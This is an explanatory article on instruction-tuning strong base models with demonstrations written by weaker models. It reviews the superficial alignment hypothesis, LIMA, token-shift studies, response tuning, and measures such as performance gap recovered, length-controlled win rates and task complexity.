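# Instruction-tuning strong base models on demonstrations written by weaker models

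## How a weak model can teach a strong one, and how success is measured

A base model is a language model that has only been through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of documents. Pretraining teaches it a great deal about subjects such as history, code and chemistry, but doesn't train it to answer requests. Developers add that through instruction tuning, which is supervised training that teaches the model to reproduce written responses to instructions, called demonstrations. People wrote the early demonstrations, and language models now write many of them. The model that writes them is usually at least as capable as the model that learns from them. When a weaker model writes demonstrations for a stronger base model, the stronger model might pick up only the habit of answering and supply better content of its own,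 or it might also pick up the weaker model's mistakes.

### What instruction tuning changes

A base model treats a bare request as the start of a document. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) includes examples from GPT-3, OpenAI's base model with 175 billion parameters. One prompt defined "serendipity" and asked for a sentence using the word. GPT-3 wrote three more definitions, each followed by the same request, as if continuing a vocabulary worksheet. Another prompt gave a recipe for stuffed zucchini and asked for a shopping list, and GPT-3 wrote the next step of the recipe. But when a prompt ended in three numbered questions about a news article, GPT-3 answered all three and got only the first wrong. The researchers picked these prompts from a set of 15, so the examples don't show how often GPT-3 continues a request instead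 of answering it.

GPT-3 could evidently answer questions about a passage, but whether it did depended on how the text was formatted. An ability that a model shows under some suitable prompt or after light training, but not by default, is usually called latent. In the same paper, the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3 was tested on whether it could tell if a snippet of a film review was positive or negative. It scored 59% with no examples in the prompt, not far above chance, and 84% with 15 worked examples. After training on human demonstrations, it scored 87% with no examples. Fifteen snippets are presumably too few to teach a model to recognize praise, but they are enough to show it what kind of answer is expected. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) said the whole tuning procedure "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had, on the grounds that it used less than 2%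 of the compute and data of pretraining.

The training itself is simple. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*, give the standard loss, the number that training tries to make small:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x_i,\,y_i)\in D}\log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here *D* is the data set, *x* an instruction, *y* its demonstration and *θ* the model's parameters. For each pair, the model assigns a probability to every token of the demonstration, given the instruction and the tokens so far, and *p* is the product of those probabilities. If a demonstration has two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2, *p* is 0.1 and the pair adds about 2.3 to the sum. If training raises the two probabilities to 0.9 and 0.8, the pair adds only about 0.33. Training adjusts the model's parameters so that it is more likely to respond to an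 instruction with text like the demonstrations.

This loss treats layout, tone and errors alike as tokens to predict, and no term in it measures whether the content is true. If a demonstration gives the wrong year for a battle, the loss falls as the model assigns that year a higher probability.

### Which model is the weak one

The weak teacher is the less capable model, which writes the demonstrations, and the strong student is the more capable model that trains on them. "Capable" here refers to measured ability, because parameter count can be very misleading. Ouyang and colleagues tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on human demonstrations and then with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards responses that people rank highly. Human raters preferred its answers to those of the 175-billion-parameter base model, but it scored much lower on tests of ability.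 On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the plausible continuation of an everyday scene, the small tuned model scored 55% and the large base model 78%. On DROP, which asks for counting and comparison over a passage, the scores were 23.9 and 35.3, with examples in the prompt for both.

A model's strength here is its capability, meaning what it gets right once it answers properly, so a small chat model can be the weaker model even while it looks like the better assistant. Studies do not always define strength this way. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) labels its pairs by size, such as 1.5 billion parameters teaching 7 billion, but it also includes a pair in which both models have 7 billion, so size cannot show which is stronger. Size also does not reliably predict how well a model teaches. Xu and colleagues trained five small base models on responses from 20 different teachers,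 and the 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 taught almost all of them better than the 27-billion-parameter version did.

One reason to care about weak teachers is cost. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, and their demonstration set had about 13,000 prompts. Xu and colleagues had each of their teacher models respond to 100,000 instructions. Developers can save a lot of money if a small, cheap model's responses work nearly as well as an expensive model's. The other reason is AI safety. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, point out that a future model might write a million lines of code that nobody can properly check. People who write demonstrations for such a model would themselves be weak teachers.

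Burns and colleagues, whose study OpenAI first released in 2023, built an experimental stand-in for that situation, and most later work borrows its vocabulary. They used base models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a large model on those imperfect labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers. The tasks were 22 language data sets recast as two-way classification, chess puzzles, and predicting which of two ChatGPT responses people preferred. Students nearly always outperformed their teachers. But except in the chess puzzles, where the model outputs a move, the teacher supplied only labels. A written response gives a student far more to copy than a single judgment does, because it contains hundreds of tokens of layout,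 tone, claims and reasoning. The results on labels are therefore only suggestive for written demonstrations.

### Performance gap recovered

The measure that Burns and colleagues introduced compares three scores on the same test:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak teacher}}$$

PGR stands for performance gap recovered, the fraction of the gap between the teacher's score and the strong ceiling that the student closes. The strong ceiling is the strong model's score after training on high-quality data for the same task. That data consists of correct labels in the OpenAI study and good demonstrations when the task is to write responses. If the teacher scores 40, the student 60 and the ceiling is 80, PGR is 20/40, or 0.5. A student that only matches its teacher gets 0, and one that reaches the ceiling gets 1.

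A student with a PGR of 0.5 has outperformed its teacher, but it may still do worse than it would have with a good prompt and no training on the teacher's data. Suppose this prompted baseline is 65. Training on the weak teacher's data has then lowered the score by five points, and the developer would have done better to leave the model alone. PGR does not reflect this drop because its formula leaves out the prompted baseline. Such a result is plausible. On seven language tasks, Burns and colleagues found that putting five correctly answered examples in the prompt became competitive with training on weak labels once the student was large enough. Training generally stayed ahead only with an extra loss term that reinforced the student's own confident predictions.

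PGR also becomes very noisy when the teacher's score is close to the ceiling. With a teacher at 78 and a ceiling at 80, a random one-point change in the student's score moves PGR by 0.5. PGR can also exceed 1, because the ceiling is only the score of another training run. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) trained strong models on a weak model's whole sequences of actions in interactive tasks, which are closer to written demonstrations than labels are. On one of these tasks, ScienceWorld, a student outscored the model trained on expert sequences.

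PGR is still the standard measure. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a report from Anthropic by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, used a 0.5-billion-parameter chat model to label data for a 4-billion-parameter base model, and also ran a carefully prompted baseline. On judging chat responses, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. A team of AI agents reached 0.97 in five days. One of the agents' better methods, which had scored 0.78, then improved Claude Sonnet 4 by half a point on Anthropic's production system, which is within the noise. A high PGR with one teacher, student and test may not carry over to others.

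### Win rates and right answers

PGR can be computed from any score, and the choice matters a great deal here. Instruction-tuning studies rely on two kinds. In the first, a language model acts as judge. In AlpacaEval 2, the tested model and a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, both respond to 805 instructions. For each instruction, a judge built on GPT-4 Turbo gives the probability that the tested model's response is better, and the average of these probabilities is the win rate. Arena-Hard, described in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024), works similarly but uses 500 harder prompts selected from real user queries. Its baseline is an early GPT-4, and each comparison runs twice with the order of the responses swapped.

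Judges of this kind like long answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, correct for that with a regression that predicts the judge's verdict from three terms:

$$P(\text{win}) = \text{logistic}\big(\text{model} + \phi\,\tanh(\Delta\text{length}/\sigma) + \text{instruction}\big)$$

The first term is specific to the tested model, the second depends on how much longer its response is than the baseline's, and the third reflects the difficulty of the instruction. Setting the length term to zero gives the length-controlled win rate, which estimates how often the model would win if its responses were as long as the baseline's. Li and colleagues' style control for Arena-Hard also adjusts for headers, bold type and lists. Both groups tested their corrections by changing only a model's instructions on how to write.

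| Test and model | Instruction on style | Raw score | Controlled score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo | be concise | 22.9 | 41.9 |
| | none | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| | as much detail as possible | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| Arena-Hard, Llama 3.1 70B | none | 44.5 | 41.7 |
| | more detail | 53.5 | 39.8 |

The raw AlpacaEval score nearly triples from the concise to the detailed version of the same model. Controlling for length removes most of this difference, but *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) found that a model's length-controlled win rate still varied between 23% and 29% depending on the requested length.

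A win rate is decent evidence of what people like but poor evidence of what a model gets right, although the second point is disputed. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) found that judges put style ahead of factuality and safety, and that their preferences did not correlate with concrete measures of knowledge. Dubois and colleagues found that length-controlled win rates rank models almost exactly as human voters do on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots (a rank correlation of 0.98). The two findings are compatible because human voters may also respond to surface features, as Dubois and colleagues concede and as crowd workers did when they rated early imitations of ChatGPT.

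The second kind of score comes from benchmarks with right answers, such as HellaSwag and DROP, where a program checks the response against a key. Format matters here too, because a model that never states its answer in the expected form can score zero. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) found several tasks on which base models scored zero and their tuned versions did not, and the film-review test shows the same effect. Once the program can read the answer, extra polish earns no more points, but a judge may still prefer a fuller, better-organised response. A change of format therefore tends to move win rates more than accuracy. A few tests don't fit neatly into either kind. IFEval, which *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) uses, checks by rule whether a response obeys constraints on length, keywords and layout, so it has right answers but measures format.

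### Two predictions

In one of the two outcomes Burns and colleagues describe, the weak teacher only needs to draw out what the strong base model can already do, because the model already has good internal representations of many tasks. The student would then copy the format of the demonstrations but answer with its own capability. The superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that later training mainly teaches a model which format to use, leads to the same expectation. Win rates should then rise well above the untuned model's, and accuracy should stay at or near the prompted baseline.

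The training loss leads to the opposite prediction, because it trains the student to reproduce the teacher's text, errors included. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, a student that simply fits weak labels would imitate its teacher perfectly, for a PGR of zero. Real training runs are short, so the student can do better than that. But pretraining also makes a model good at continuing a text in the style of its writer, and mediocre answers are easy to imitate. On this view, accuracy falls from the prompted baseline towards the teacher's score, which in the worked example means from 65 towards 40. A student that stops at 60 has already lost 5 points, even though its PGR is 0.5.

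## What a base model learns from a small set of demonstrations

The expectation that a strong student copies only the format of its demonstrations rests on research into how little tuning a base model needs. The central claim of that research is the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) named in *LIMA*. It holds that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and capabilities during pretraining, and that alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". Alignment here means instruction tuning and any reinforcement learning that follows, and has little to do with a model's goals or values. A base model can continue a text in many formats, such as a forum thread, a worksheet or an encyclopedia entry. If the hypothesis is right, tuning makes the helpful answer the default format.

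Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) object in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* that "knowledge", "capabilities" and "formats" have no precise meaning in the hypothesis, so supporters and critics have tested different claims under the same name. These researchers and others have since tried to measure the claim more exactly, but its influence comes from the original experiments.

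### LIMA's thousand examples

Zhou and colleagues reasoned that if tuning mostly teaches a format, a small set of examples should be enough. They collected 1,000 prompts with responses, about 750,000 tokens in total. Of these, 400 came from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. They wrote the other 200 themselves. They included prompts on many subjects but kept the responses in one style. For example, they took only top Stack Exchange answers with a score of at least 10, then dropped any that were very short or long, used the first person or referred to other answers.

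LIMA is LLaMA 65B, a 65-billion-parameter base model from Meta, fine-tuned on this set. Crowd workers compared its responses with those of other models on 300 new prompts, and could say that neither response was significantly better. They judged LIMA's response equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. They also tended to prefer LIMA to Alpaca 65B, the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model.

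Raters preferred GPT-4's response to LIMA's in 57% of cases, and the other 43% includes ties. Such preferences are better evidence about format than about capability. Zhou and colleagues did not run LIMA on benchmarks with right answers, so the study doesn't show whether LIMA got more or fewer facts right than LLaMA 65B would have with a good prompt.

The stronger evidence for latent ability comes from small additions to the data. LIMA's 1,000 training examples were all single exchanges, and it failed on 15 of 42 turns in ten test conversations. When the researchers added 30 dialogues and trained it again, it failed on 1 of 46, and the share of turns they rated excellent rose from 45% to 76%. Thirty dialogues can hardly teach a model to follow a conversation from nothing. In another trial, the researchers added six examples with demanding layouts, such as a product page with set headings.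 The model could then write a marketing plan with the sections a user specified, although the data contained no marketing plans. The tests were small, however, and the researchers graded the responses themselves.

Zhou and colleagues also varied the training data, using the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and a baseline of 2,000 examples. ChatGPT graded the helpfulness of the responses from 1 to 6. Using up to 16 times as much Stack Exchange data did not improve the scores, but filtering the data for quality and style raised them by about 0.5 points. The filters selected for well-regarded content and a uniform style at once, so it is hard to tell which helped. Only responses with headings, bullet points or numbered lists could score a 6 under the grading instructions, so the gain could be due to layout.

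In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, Kung and Peng (2023) tuned an older 770-million-parameter model on hundreds of language tasks and tested it on tasks it had not seen. On classification tasks, training on one example per task raised the share of responses that were a permitted label from 27% to 97%, and accuracy rose from 13% to 43%. But guessing at random among the permitted labels scored 42.6%, so nearly all of the early gain could have come from learning the answer format. The result fits the hypothesis as far as format goes, but it also means that a jump in score after light tuning does not prove that the base model could already do the task.

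### Which tokens change

Zhou and colleagues used the quality of the responses to infer what tuning changes. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, examined the changes token by token. They had a tuned model write a full answer to a question, always taking its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the question and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the tuned model's next token. They counted the position as unshifted if the base model ranked that token first, marginal if second or third, and shifted if lower.

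Across 1,000 questions run through Llama 2 7B and its chat version, an average of 77.7% of positions were unshifted, and 92.2% were either unshifted or marginal. Across three pairs of base and tuned models, including two in which the tuning was purely supervised, only 5% to 8% of positions shifted. The tokens that shifted most often were words like "Hello", "Thank", "However" and "Remember", and the openings of lists, apologies and refusals. In one answer about a dog breed, the word "Chihuahua" and the facts about the dog's weight and length were mostly at unshifted positions. Shifts were most common near the start of an answer.

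Part of this agreement comes from the method. At every step, the base model receives the tuned model's text up to that point, so it never has to write an answer by itself. Once a response has opened with "Thank you for asking! The", a base model can continue it fluently. The agreement is good evidence that the base model can supply the content once something else has set the format, but weaker evidence that the two models would have given the same answer.

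The count also weights every token equally. If tuning led a model to name the wrong city in a 100-token answer, 99 positions could still be unshifted. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) compare the situation to chess, where a weak program might choose the same move as a strong one 95% of the time, yet working out which 5% of its moves to change, and how, could be very complicated. *Sparse but Critical*, a 2026 study, tracked reinforcement learning on a mathematics model and found that the changes were concentrated in a small subset of tokens while most stayed stable. A low share of shifted tokens therefore doesn't rule out a change in capability.

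Later counts are close to the first. In *The Imitation Game* (2026), supervised tuning on reasoning data left 78.9% of positions unshifted and shifted 5.5%. The results are somewhat different for models that write out long chains of reasoning. In *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model with 1.5-billion-parameter models from the same family. The models again differed mostly on stylistic tokens, such as "wait" and "perhaps". But the large model's rate of disagreement with the small base and chat models fell to about 20% early in the response, then rose to about 30% and stayed there. A small reasoning model disagreed with the large one much less throughout, so size doesn't explain the pattern. The researchers conclude that reasoning is less superficial than instruction following.

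If tuning changes so little, a prompt might have the same effect. Lin and colleagues wrote URIAL, a fixed prompt of about 1,000 tokens containing general rules for an assistant and three example answers. Each answer began by engaging with the user's question, and most then gave a detailed list and a short summary. In their test, GPT-4 graded the helpfulness of responses from 1 to 5. The base version of Llama 2 70B scored 3.70 with a bare template and 4.72 with URIAL, while the official chat version scored 4.50. The style of the examples seems to have mattered a lot, since Llama 2 7B scored 3.32 with plainly written examples and 4.22 with the full prompt. Lin and colleagues do not recommend URIAL as a replacement for tuning in coding, mathematics or interactive tasks.

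The prompt did less well on MT-Bench, a standard test. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues tried it on nine base models in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024), and each had a lower average score than its official tuned version. The GPT-4 base model scored 6.50 out of 10 with the prompt, and the tuned version scored 8.99. Much of that gap came from the second turn of each conversation, which the prompt's examples did not cover. On the first turn alone, the scores were 7.96 and 8.96. The official models had also received much more elaborate training than a thousand demonstrations.

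Zhao and colleagues also found that some of a base model's apparent weakness comes from how text is sampled from it. When they always took the most probable token and penalized repetition, Mistral 7B scored 6.61 on the first turn with no examples and 7.00 with the fixed prompt. In any study that uses a prompted baseline, poor sampling can therefore make the base model look much less able than it is.

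### Responses without instructions, and one narrow task

Hewitt and colleagues removed even more from the training by replacing every instruction in LIMA with an empty string, so the model trained on the responses alone. They call this response tuning. They compared the response-tuned and untuned versions of each base model with a version tuned on LIMA in the usual way, using length-controlled win rates from AlpacaEval, where 50% would mean equal quality. Response-tuned Llama 2 7B won 43.3% of the time, and the untuned base model won 2.4%. For OLMo 7B, whose developers did not deliberately include instruction data in pretraining, the figures were 43.7% and 4.7%.

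The response-tuned models must have learned to connect instructions with answers during pretraining. Hewitt and colleagues checked this by taking pairs of instructions and asking how often a model satisfies

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) > p_\theta(y' \mid x)$$

where *y* is the right response to instruction *x* and *y′* is a good response to some other instruction. Llama 2 7B did so 80.4% of the time before tuning and 77.4% after it. So the base model could already match answers to questions about as well as the tuned one. It presumably failed to answer because it gave other kinds of continuation a higher probability than either response. Training on responses makes the whole class of answers more likely, and the model's existing ability to match them to instructions does the rest.

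*Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (An, Kim and Kim, 2024) reports similar results with four newer base models and three data sets. Human raters found 90% of the responses from Gemma 2 9B acceptable after response tuning. Ordinary tuning, which includes the instructions, mainly made responses fit the request more closely. Llama 3.1 8B met 77% of the separate requirements in a set of detailed prompts after ordinary tuning, compared with 69% after response tuning. The response-tuned version was also less likely to use a list where one was suitable.

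The responses in these experiments still had a suitable format for general questions. In their second experiment, Hewitt and colleagues tuned the models on one narrow task whose format would be wrong for almost anything else, then tested the models on the same broad range of instructions.

| Training data | Examples | Llama 2 7B win rate | OLMo 7B win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0 | 2.4% | 4.7% |
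| Short Python programs | 374 | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| School mathematics problems | 1,000 | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 571 | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 1,000 | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 1,000 | 2.1% | 6.3% |

A model trained only on poems could write a biography or a recipe in prose when asked for one. Models trained on chess games, however, answered nearly every request with a list of moves, perhaps because almost all the games begin in one of a few ways. Apart from chess, the win rates run from about 10% to 30%, which is far from parity but at least double what the same base model gets by continuing the prompt.

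The models reproduced the content and overall form of their training data mostly on similar prompts, but a few small, very regular habits appeared on other prompts too. The model tuned on mathematics used the data set's notation whenever a prompt resembled a school mathematics problem. On most other prompts it wrote an ordinary answer, but still ended it with the four hash signs and number that close every solution in the training data. The recipe model began an answer about the names of US states with a hyphen, as if starting a list of ingredients.

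Hewitt and colleagues tested how simple the change from base model to assistant could be by writing three rules by hand. They multiplied the base model's probability for each next token by a factor from the rules, then rescaled the results to sum to one. The rules gradually raised the probability of ending the response, changed the probabilities of 15 words by fixed amounts and penalized repetition. Without any training, this raised Llama 2 7B's win rate from 2.4% to 24.4%, about as high as the best result from the narrow tasks. Removing any one rule reduced the win rate to between 10% and 16%. The rules contain no facts about the world, so any correct information in the responses came from the base model.

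### From the hypothesis to weak teachers

These results make it tempting to conclude that a weak teacher's demonstrations would do just as well as a strong one's. If the base model supplies the content and a few poems can turn it into a passable assistant, it is not obvious why the teacher's ability should matter. The argument needs four premises:

1. The strong base model already has the ability to do the task.
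2. Demonstrations mainly select the format in which it uses that ability.
3. The weak teacher's responses show the right format.
4. Training on those responses does not also install the teacher's errors.

If all four hold, the student's accuracy should stay near the prompted baseline.

The superficial alignment hypothesis amounts to the first two premises, stated for models in general. The evidence for them is fairly good, at least for ordinary questions. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) separates ability from format by testing whether models keep track of objects over the course of a story. Instruction tuning raised OLMo 2's scores by up to 52.4 percentage points when the model had to answer an open-ended question, but it did not improve performance on an implicit version of the test, and one small model dropped from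 88.5% to 78.0%. The tuned models had become better at expressing what they could already track. The premise that the ability is already present still has to be checked for each task, because the hypothesis is only that capabilities come "almost entirely" from pretraining, and Lin and colleagues expected code and mathematics to need more.

Whether a weak teacher shows the right format depends on the teacher and the task. For everyday requests, it probably does. Small chat models write fluent, well-organized responses, and the single-task results suggest that a student can manage with a format that is far from ideal. Harder tasks are less certain. LIMA had trouble with complex layouts until it trained on six examples of them, and a teacher that cannot write such documents could not supply those examples. Format can also affect how well a model reasons. Zhou and colleagues suspected that opening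 with an acknowledgment of the question helped LIMA think in steps. A weak teacher that usually gives short answers without working could teach a strong student to skip working that it needs.

The hypothesis concerns where a model's good answers come from, so the premise about errors does not follow from it. A model could have learned everything it knows in pretraining and still learn from its demonstrations to give worse answers than it can. It would not need to acquire any new false beliefs, because pretraining text contains careless and mistaken answers as well as good ones, and a base model can continue either kind. If tuning selects a subdistribution of what the model can already write, that subdistribution could be "answers by someone who is often wrong about chemistry" just as it could be "answers with a numbered list".

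LIMA showed that 1,000 examples are enough to select a format, but a larger set may teach more than a format. Developers who use cheap teachers tend to generate tens of thousands of responses. With that much data, a teacher's mistakes can recur often enough to form a pattern, and base models learn patterns, as the example of the four hash signs shows.

The single-task results are less reassuring on this point than they appear. The poetry model wrote good prose because most test prompts were nothing like its training prompts. On similar prompts, the training data had its full effect. A weak teacher usually answers the same broad range of questions that users will later ask the student, so its errors occur where the demonstrations have the most influence.

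LIMA did not test whether a model copies errors from its demonstrations, because people wrote or selected every response for quality. A model that copied the content would have given much the same answers as one that copied only the format. The 7B experiment with unfiltered Stack Exchange answers came closer to a test, but it changed style along with quality and did not check responses against an answer key. The comparison with Alpaca 65B is also confounded, because the two data sets differed in length, style and subject as well as in who wrote them.

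Kung and Peng trained a model on instructions that contained wrong worked examples, paired with correct responses. The model did almost as well as it did with right examples, as long as there were no more than 50 training items per task. This shows that a model can learn to ignore bad examples in its prompt when that helps it predict a good response. The experiment does not directly test training on a weak teacher's responses, where the errors are in the text the model has to predict and ignoring them would not help it do so.

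Another finding suggests that the content of demonstrations also affects a base model's answers. Zhao and colleagues put six examples in the prompt but replaced each answer with one to a different question in the same category, so that the style still fitted. Mistral 7B scored 4.63, compared with 6.52 with no examples and 7.43 with the correct answers. With only three examples, the swap did much less harm, and the model scored 6.24. However, the experiment used prompting rather than training, and an answer to the wrong question is a cruder fault than a weak model's typical mistake.

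An and colleagues trained their models on responses from GPT-4, a much stronger model than the students. Average accuracy on six benchmarks still fell, from 59.9% to 56.2% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 64.9% to 60.5% for Gemma 2 9B. Some of the drop may reflect a change in how the models answer, and scores on one of the knowledge tests rose. But if tuning on a strong teacher's responses can lower a base model's accuracy by about four points, there is little reason to assume that a weak teacher's responses would leave it unchanged. Measuring that loss requires training strong base models on a weaker model's responses and comparing their accuracy with the prompted baseline.

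## How much of instruction tuning is only format

LIMA and its successors showed that a base model needs little data to answer like an assistant, but they gave much less evidence about tasks with right answers, where a well-formatted response can still be wrong. Three later studies tried to measure how much of the gain from tuning is format. One put the boundary between format and the rest of the gain at a number of training examples, another at one layer of the network, and the third at a number of bits.

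### Scores against the number of examples

If tuning teaches only a format, a model's score should stop rising after a small number of examples. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) tested this in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*. They trained Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral base models on sets ranging from 100 examples to the full training set, then tested them with no examples in the prompt. The tasks included school mathematics (GSM8K, with 7,500 training examples), questions that require looking up one fact to find another (2,700) and programming (10,000).

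The scores roughly followed a power law:

$$P = a\,D^{1/b}$$

Here *P* is the score in percent, *D* is the number of examples, and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to each model and task. For Llama 3 8B on mathematics, *a* was 19.47 and *b* was 7.66, which gives scores of about 36% with 100 examples, 48% with 1,000 and 62% with all 7,500. Every tenfold increase in data multiplies the score by 10^(1/*b*), or about 1.35 here. On programming, *b* was 23.43 for the same model, so ten times as much data raised the score by only about a tenth, close to what the hypothesis predicts.

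A power law has no plateau, and Raghavendra and colleagues take this as evidence against the hypothesis. But the gain per example shrinks quickly. On the mathematics curve, going from 100 to 1,000 examples adds 12 points, and the next 6,500 add only 14. The power law also can't hold indefinitely, since this curve would pass 100% at about 280,000 examples. The base model mattered a lot too. According to the fitted curves, Llama 3 70B scores about 69% in mathematics with 1,000 examples, which is more than the 8B model reaches with the full set.

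To find out what the models learned from the extra examples, the researchers had GPT-4o sort their wrong answers by type of error. Format errors had mostly leveled off after 100 examples, while reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling as the training set grew to its full size. So the hypothesis seems right about how quickly a model learns a format, but the models needed more than format for mathematics. The experiment doesn't show whether they learned new reasoning or became more reliable at reasoning they could already do.

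Raghavendra and colleagues also trained two versions of Llama 3 8B on 1,000 examples each, one on LIMA's general examples and one on examples of the task. GPT-4o then judged which version's response was better.

| Test | Training examples | Accuracy | Preferred by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | LIMA | 14.7% | 84.4% |
| | the task's own | 46.5% | 0.24% |
| Two-step questions | LIMA | 21% | 20% |
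| | the task's own | 36% | 57% |

In mathematics, the judge nearly always preferred the LIMA version, even though it was wrong about six times out of seven. The judge evidently favored its fuller, chatbot-like style over that of the other version, which had learned the data set's terse format of short sub-questions and calculations. On the two-step questions, the judge's preferences agreed with the accuracy scores, perhaps because the training answers for those questions read more like ordinary explanations.

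### What the output layer can explain

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, looked at where in the model the change takes place. Most of a language model's layers work together to turn the text so far into a vector *h*. A final matrix *W*, the output layer, turns that vector into a score for each possible next token. Chen and colleagues call knowledge superficial if a model can gain it by changing only this last step:

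$$\text{token scores} = (W + \Delta W)\,h$$

Changing *W* can make an answer more likely to start with "To" than with a heading mark, but it cannot change how the earlier layers relate the numbers in a problem.

The researchers started from a base model and its official chat version. They froze the base model, added a trainable Δ*W*, and adjusted it until the base model's next-token probabilities matched the chat model's as closely as possible. They trained on the chat model's predictions instead of outside text so that the change would contain only what chat training had added. The superficial share of the gain is then

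$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{base with new output layer} - \text{base}}{\text{chat} - \text{base}}$$

Their scores give these shares:

| Base model | School mathematics | Truthful, informative answers | Avoiding harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 53% | 94% | 100% |
| Llama 2 13B | 62% | 67% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 25% | 74% | 93% |
| Qwen 3B | 38% | 74% | 100% |

The last two columns use only 100 test questions each, so differences between models there may be noise. The contrast between refusing harmful requests and doing mathematics is much too large to be noise. A refusal depends mostly on how the response begins, and the Llama 2 base and chat models differed most in about the first ten tokens. The new output layer removed nearly all of that difference but much less of the difference later in the response.

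Even in mathematics, a change of format accounted for some of the improvement. In one problem, the model had to find the total cost of three dozen donuts at $68 a dozen, two dozen cupcakes at $80 and six dozen cheesecakes at $55. The base model added the three prices and answered $203. With the new output layer, it began with "To find the total cost" and correctly worked out $204, $160 and $330, but added them up to $894 instead of $694. The model could evidently multiply, but it needed a format that let it write out the steps. The chat model got both the multiplication and the addition right.

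Chen and colleagues also trained models on LIMA's data and gave them the same test. Accuracy rose from 3.7% to 5.8% for Llama 2 7B, but fell from 22.4% to 1.4% for Mistral 7B and from 63.8% to 49.1% for Qwen 3B. The marking program took the last number in a response as the answer, so it may have marked some correct answers wrong because the model went on to mention another number. Still, training on a thousand carefully chosen demonstrations doesn't guarantee that a model keeps its earlier accuracy.

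Counting only changes to the output layer as superficial is somewhat arbitrary. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no reason to single out a linear layer, and they found that training this layer alone gave lower accuracy than other light methods while storing more information. The shares above therefore probably underestimate how much ability was latent.

### Counting bits

Vergara-Browne and colleagues propose a measure that covers prompts, weight changes and training data alike. They call it task complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task:

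$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\,\text{length}(P) : \text{score}(P_\theta) \ge \delta\,\}$$

*T* is the task, *δ* is the target score, and *θ* stands for the weights of a model that the program *P* can use. The weights don't count toward the program's length. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that reaching the target score on many tasks takes a very long program without a pretrained model but only a short one with it.

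In practice, a program is a Python script plus any data it loads, and its length is their combined size in bits, not counting standard software libraries. For a prompt, the script stores the text and puts it before every question. For a small weight update, the script stores the changes to the weights, typically at 16 bits each, and adds them to the model. For a small data set, the script stores the examples and trains the model on them before answering any questions.

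The programs use the model to compress their text, so text that the model gives probability *p* takes up −log₂ *p* bits. A demonstration with a probability of 0.1 takes up about 3.3 bits. This length is the training loss in different units, so demonstrations the model already expects take up almost no space.

On school mathematics, the untuned base models scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A 545-byte program, most of which was the script, raised Olmo 3 32B's score to 72.2%. A program of about 150 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%, and longer programs added little. On translation, a 499-byte program raised Olmo 3 7B's BLEU score, which measures how closely a translation matches a reference, from 22.6 to 34.4. By comparison, Olmo 3 7B learned from roughly 24 terabytes of text in pretraining.

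The researchers then compared base models with their officially tuned versions. The base version of Olmo 3 7B needed a program of about 625 kilobytes to reach the best score they could get in mathematics, and one of about 3 megabytes for IFEval, which tests rule-based instructions. With the tuned version, making the program longer than about one kilobyte had little effect on the score. They conclude that pretraining makes good performance reachable and that later training shortens the program needed to reach it. Part of this drop in length may be because the developers' tuning data included training examples for both tests.

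All of these sizes are upper bounds, since nobody can compute the shortest possible program, and some are very loose. For the 3-billion-parameter model SmolLM3, the mathematics score leveled off only at 50 billion bits, roughly the number needed to store every weight afresh. A program could in principle store the training data instead and repeat the training. The mathematics data compresses to about 30 million bits, so the shortest program should be over a thousand times smaller than the bound.

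### One result, two readings

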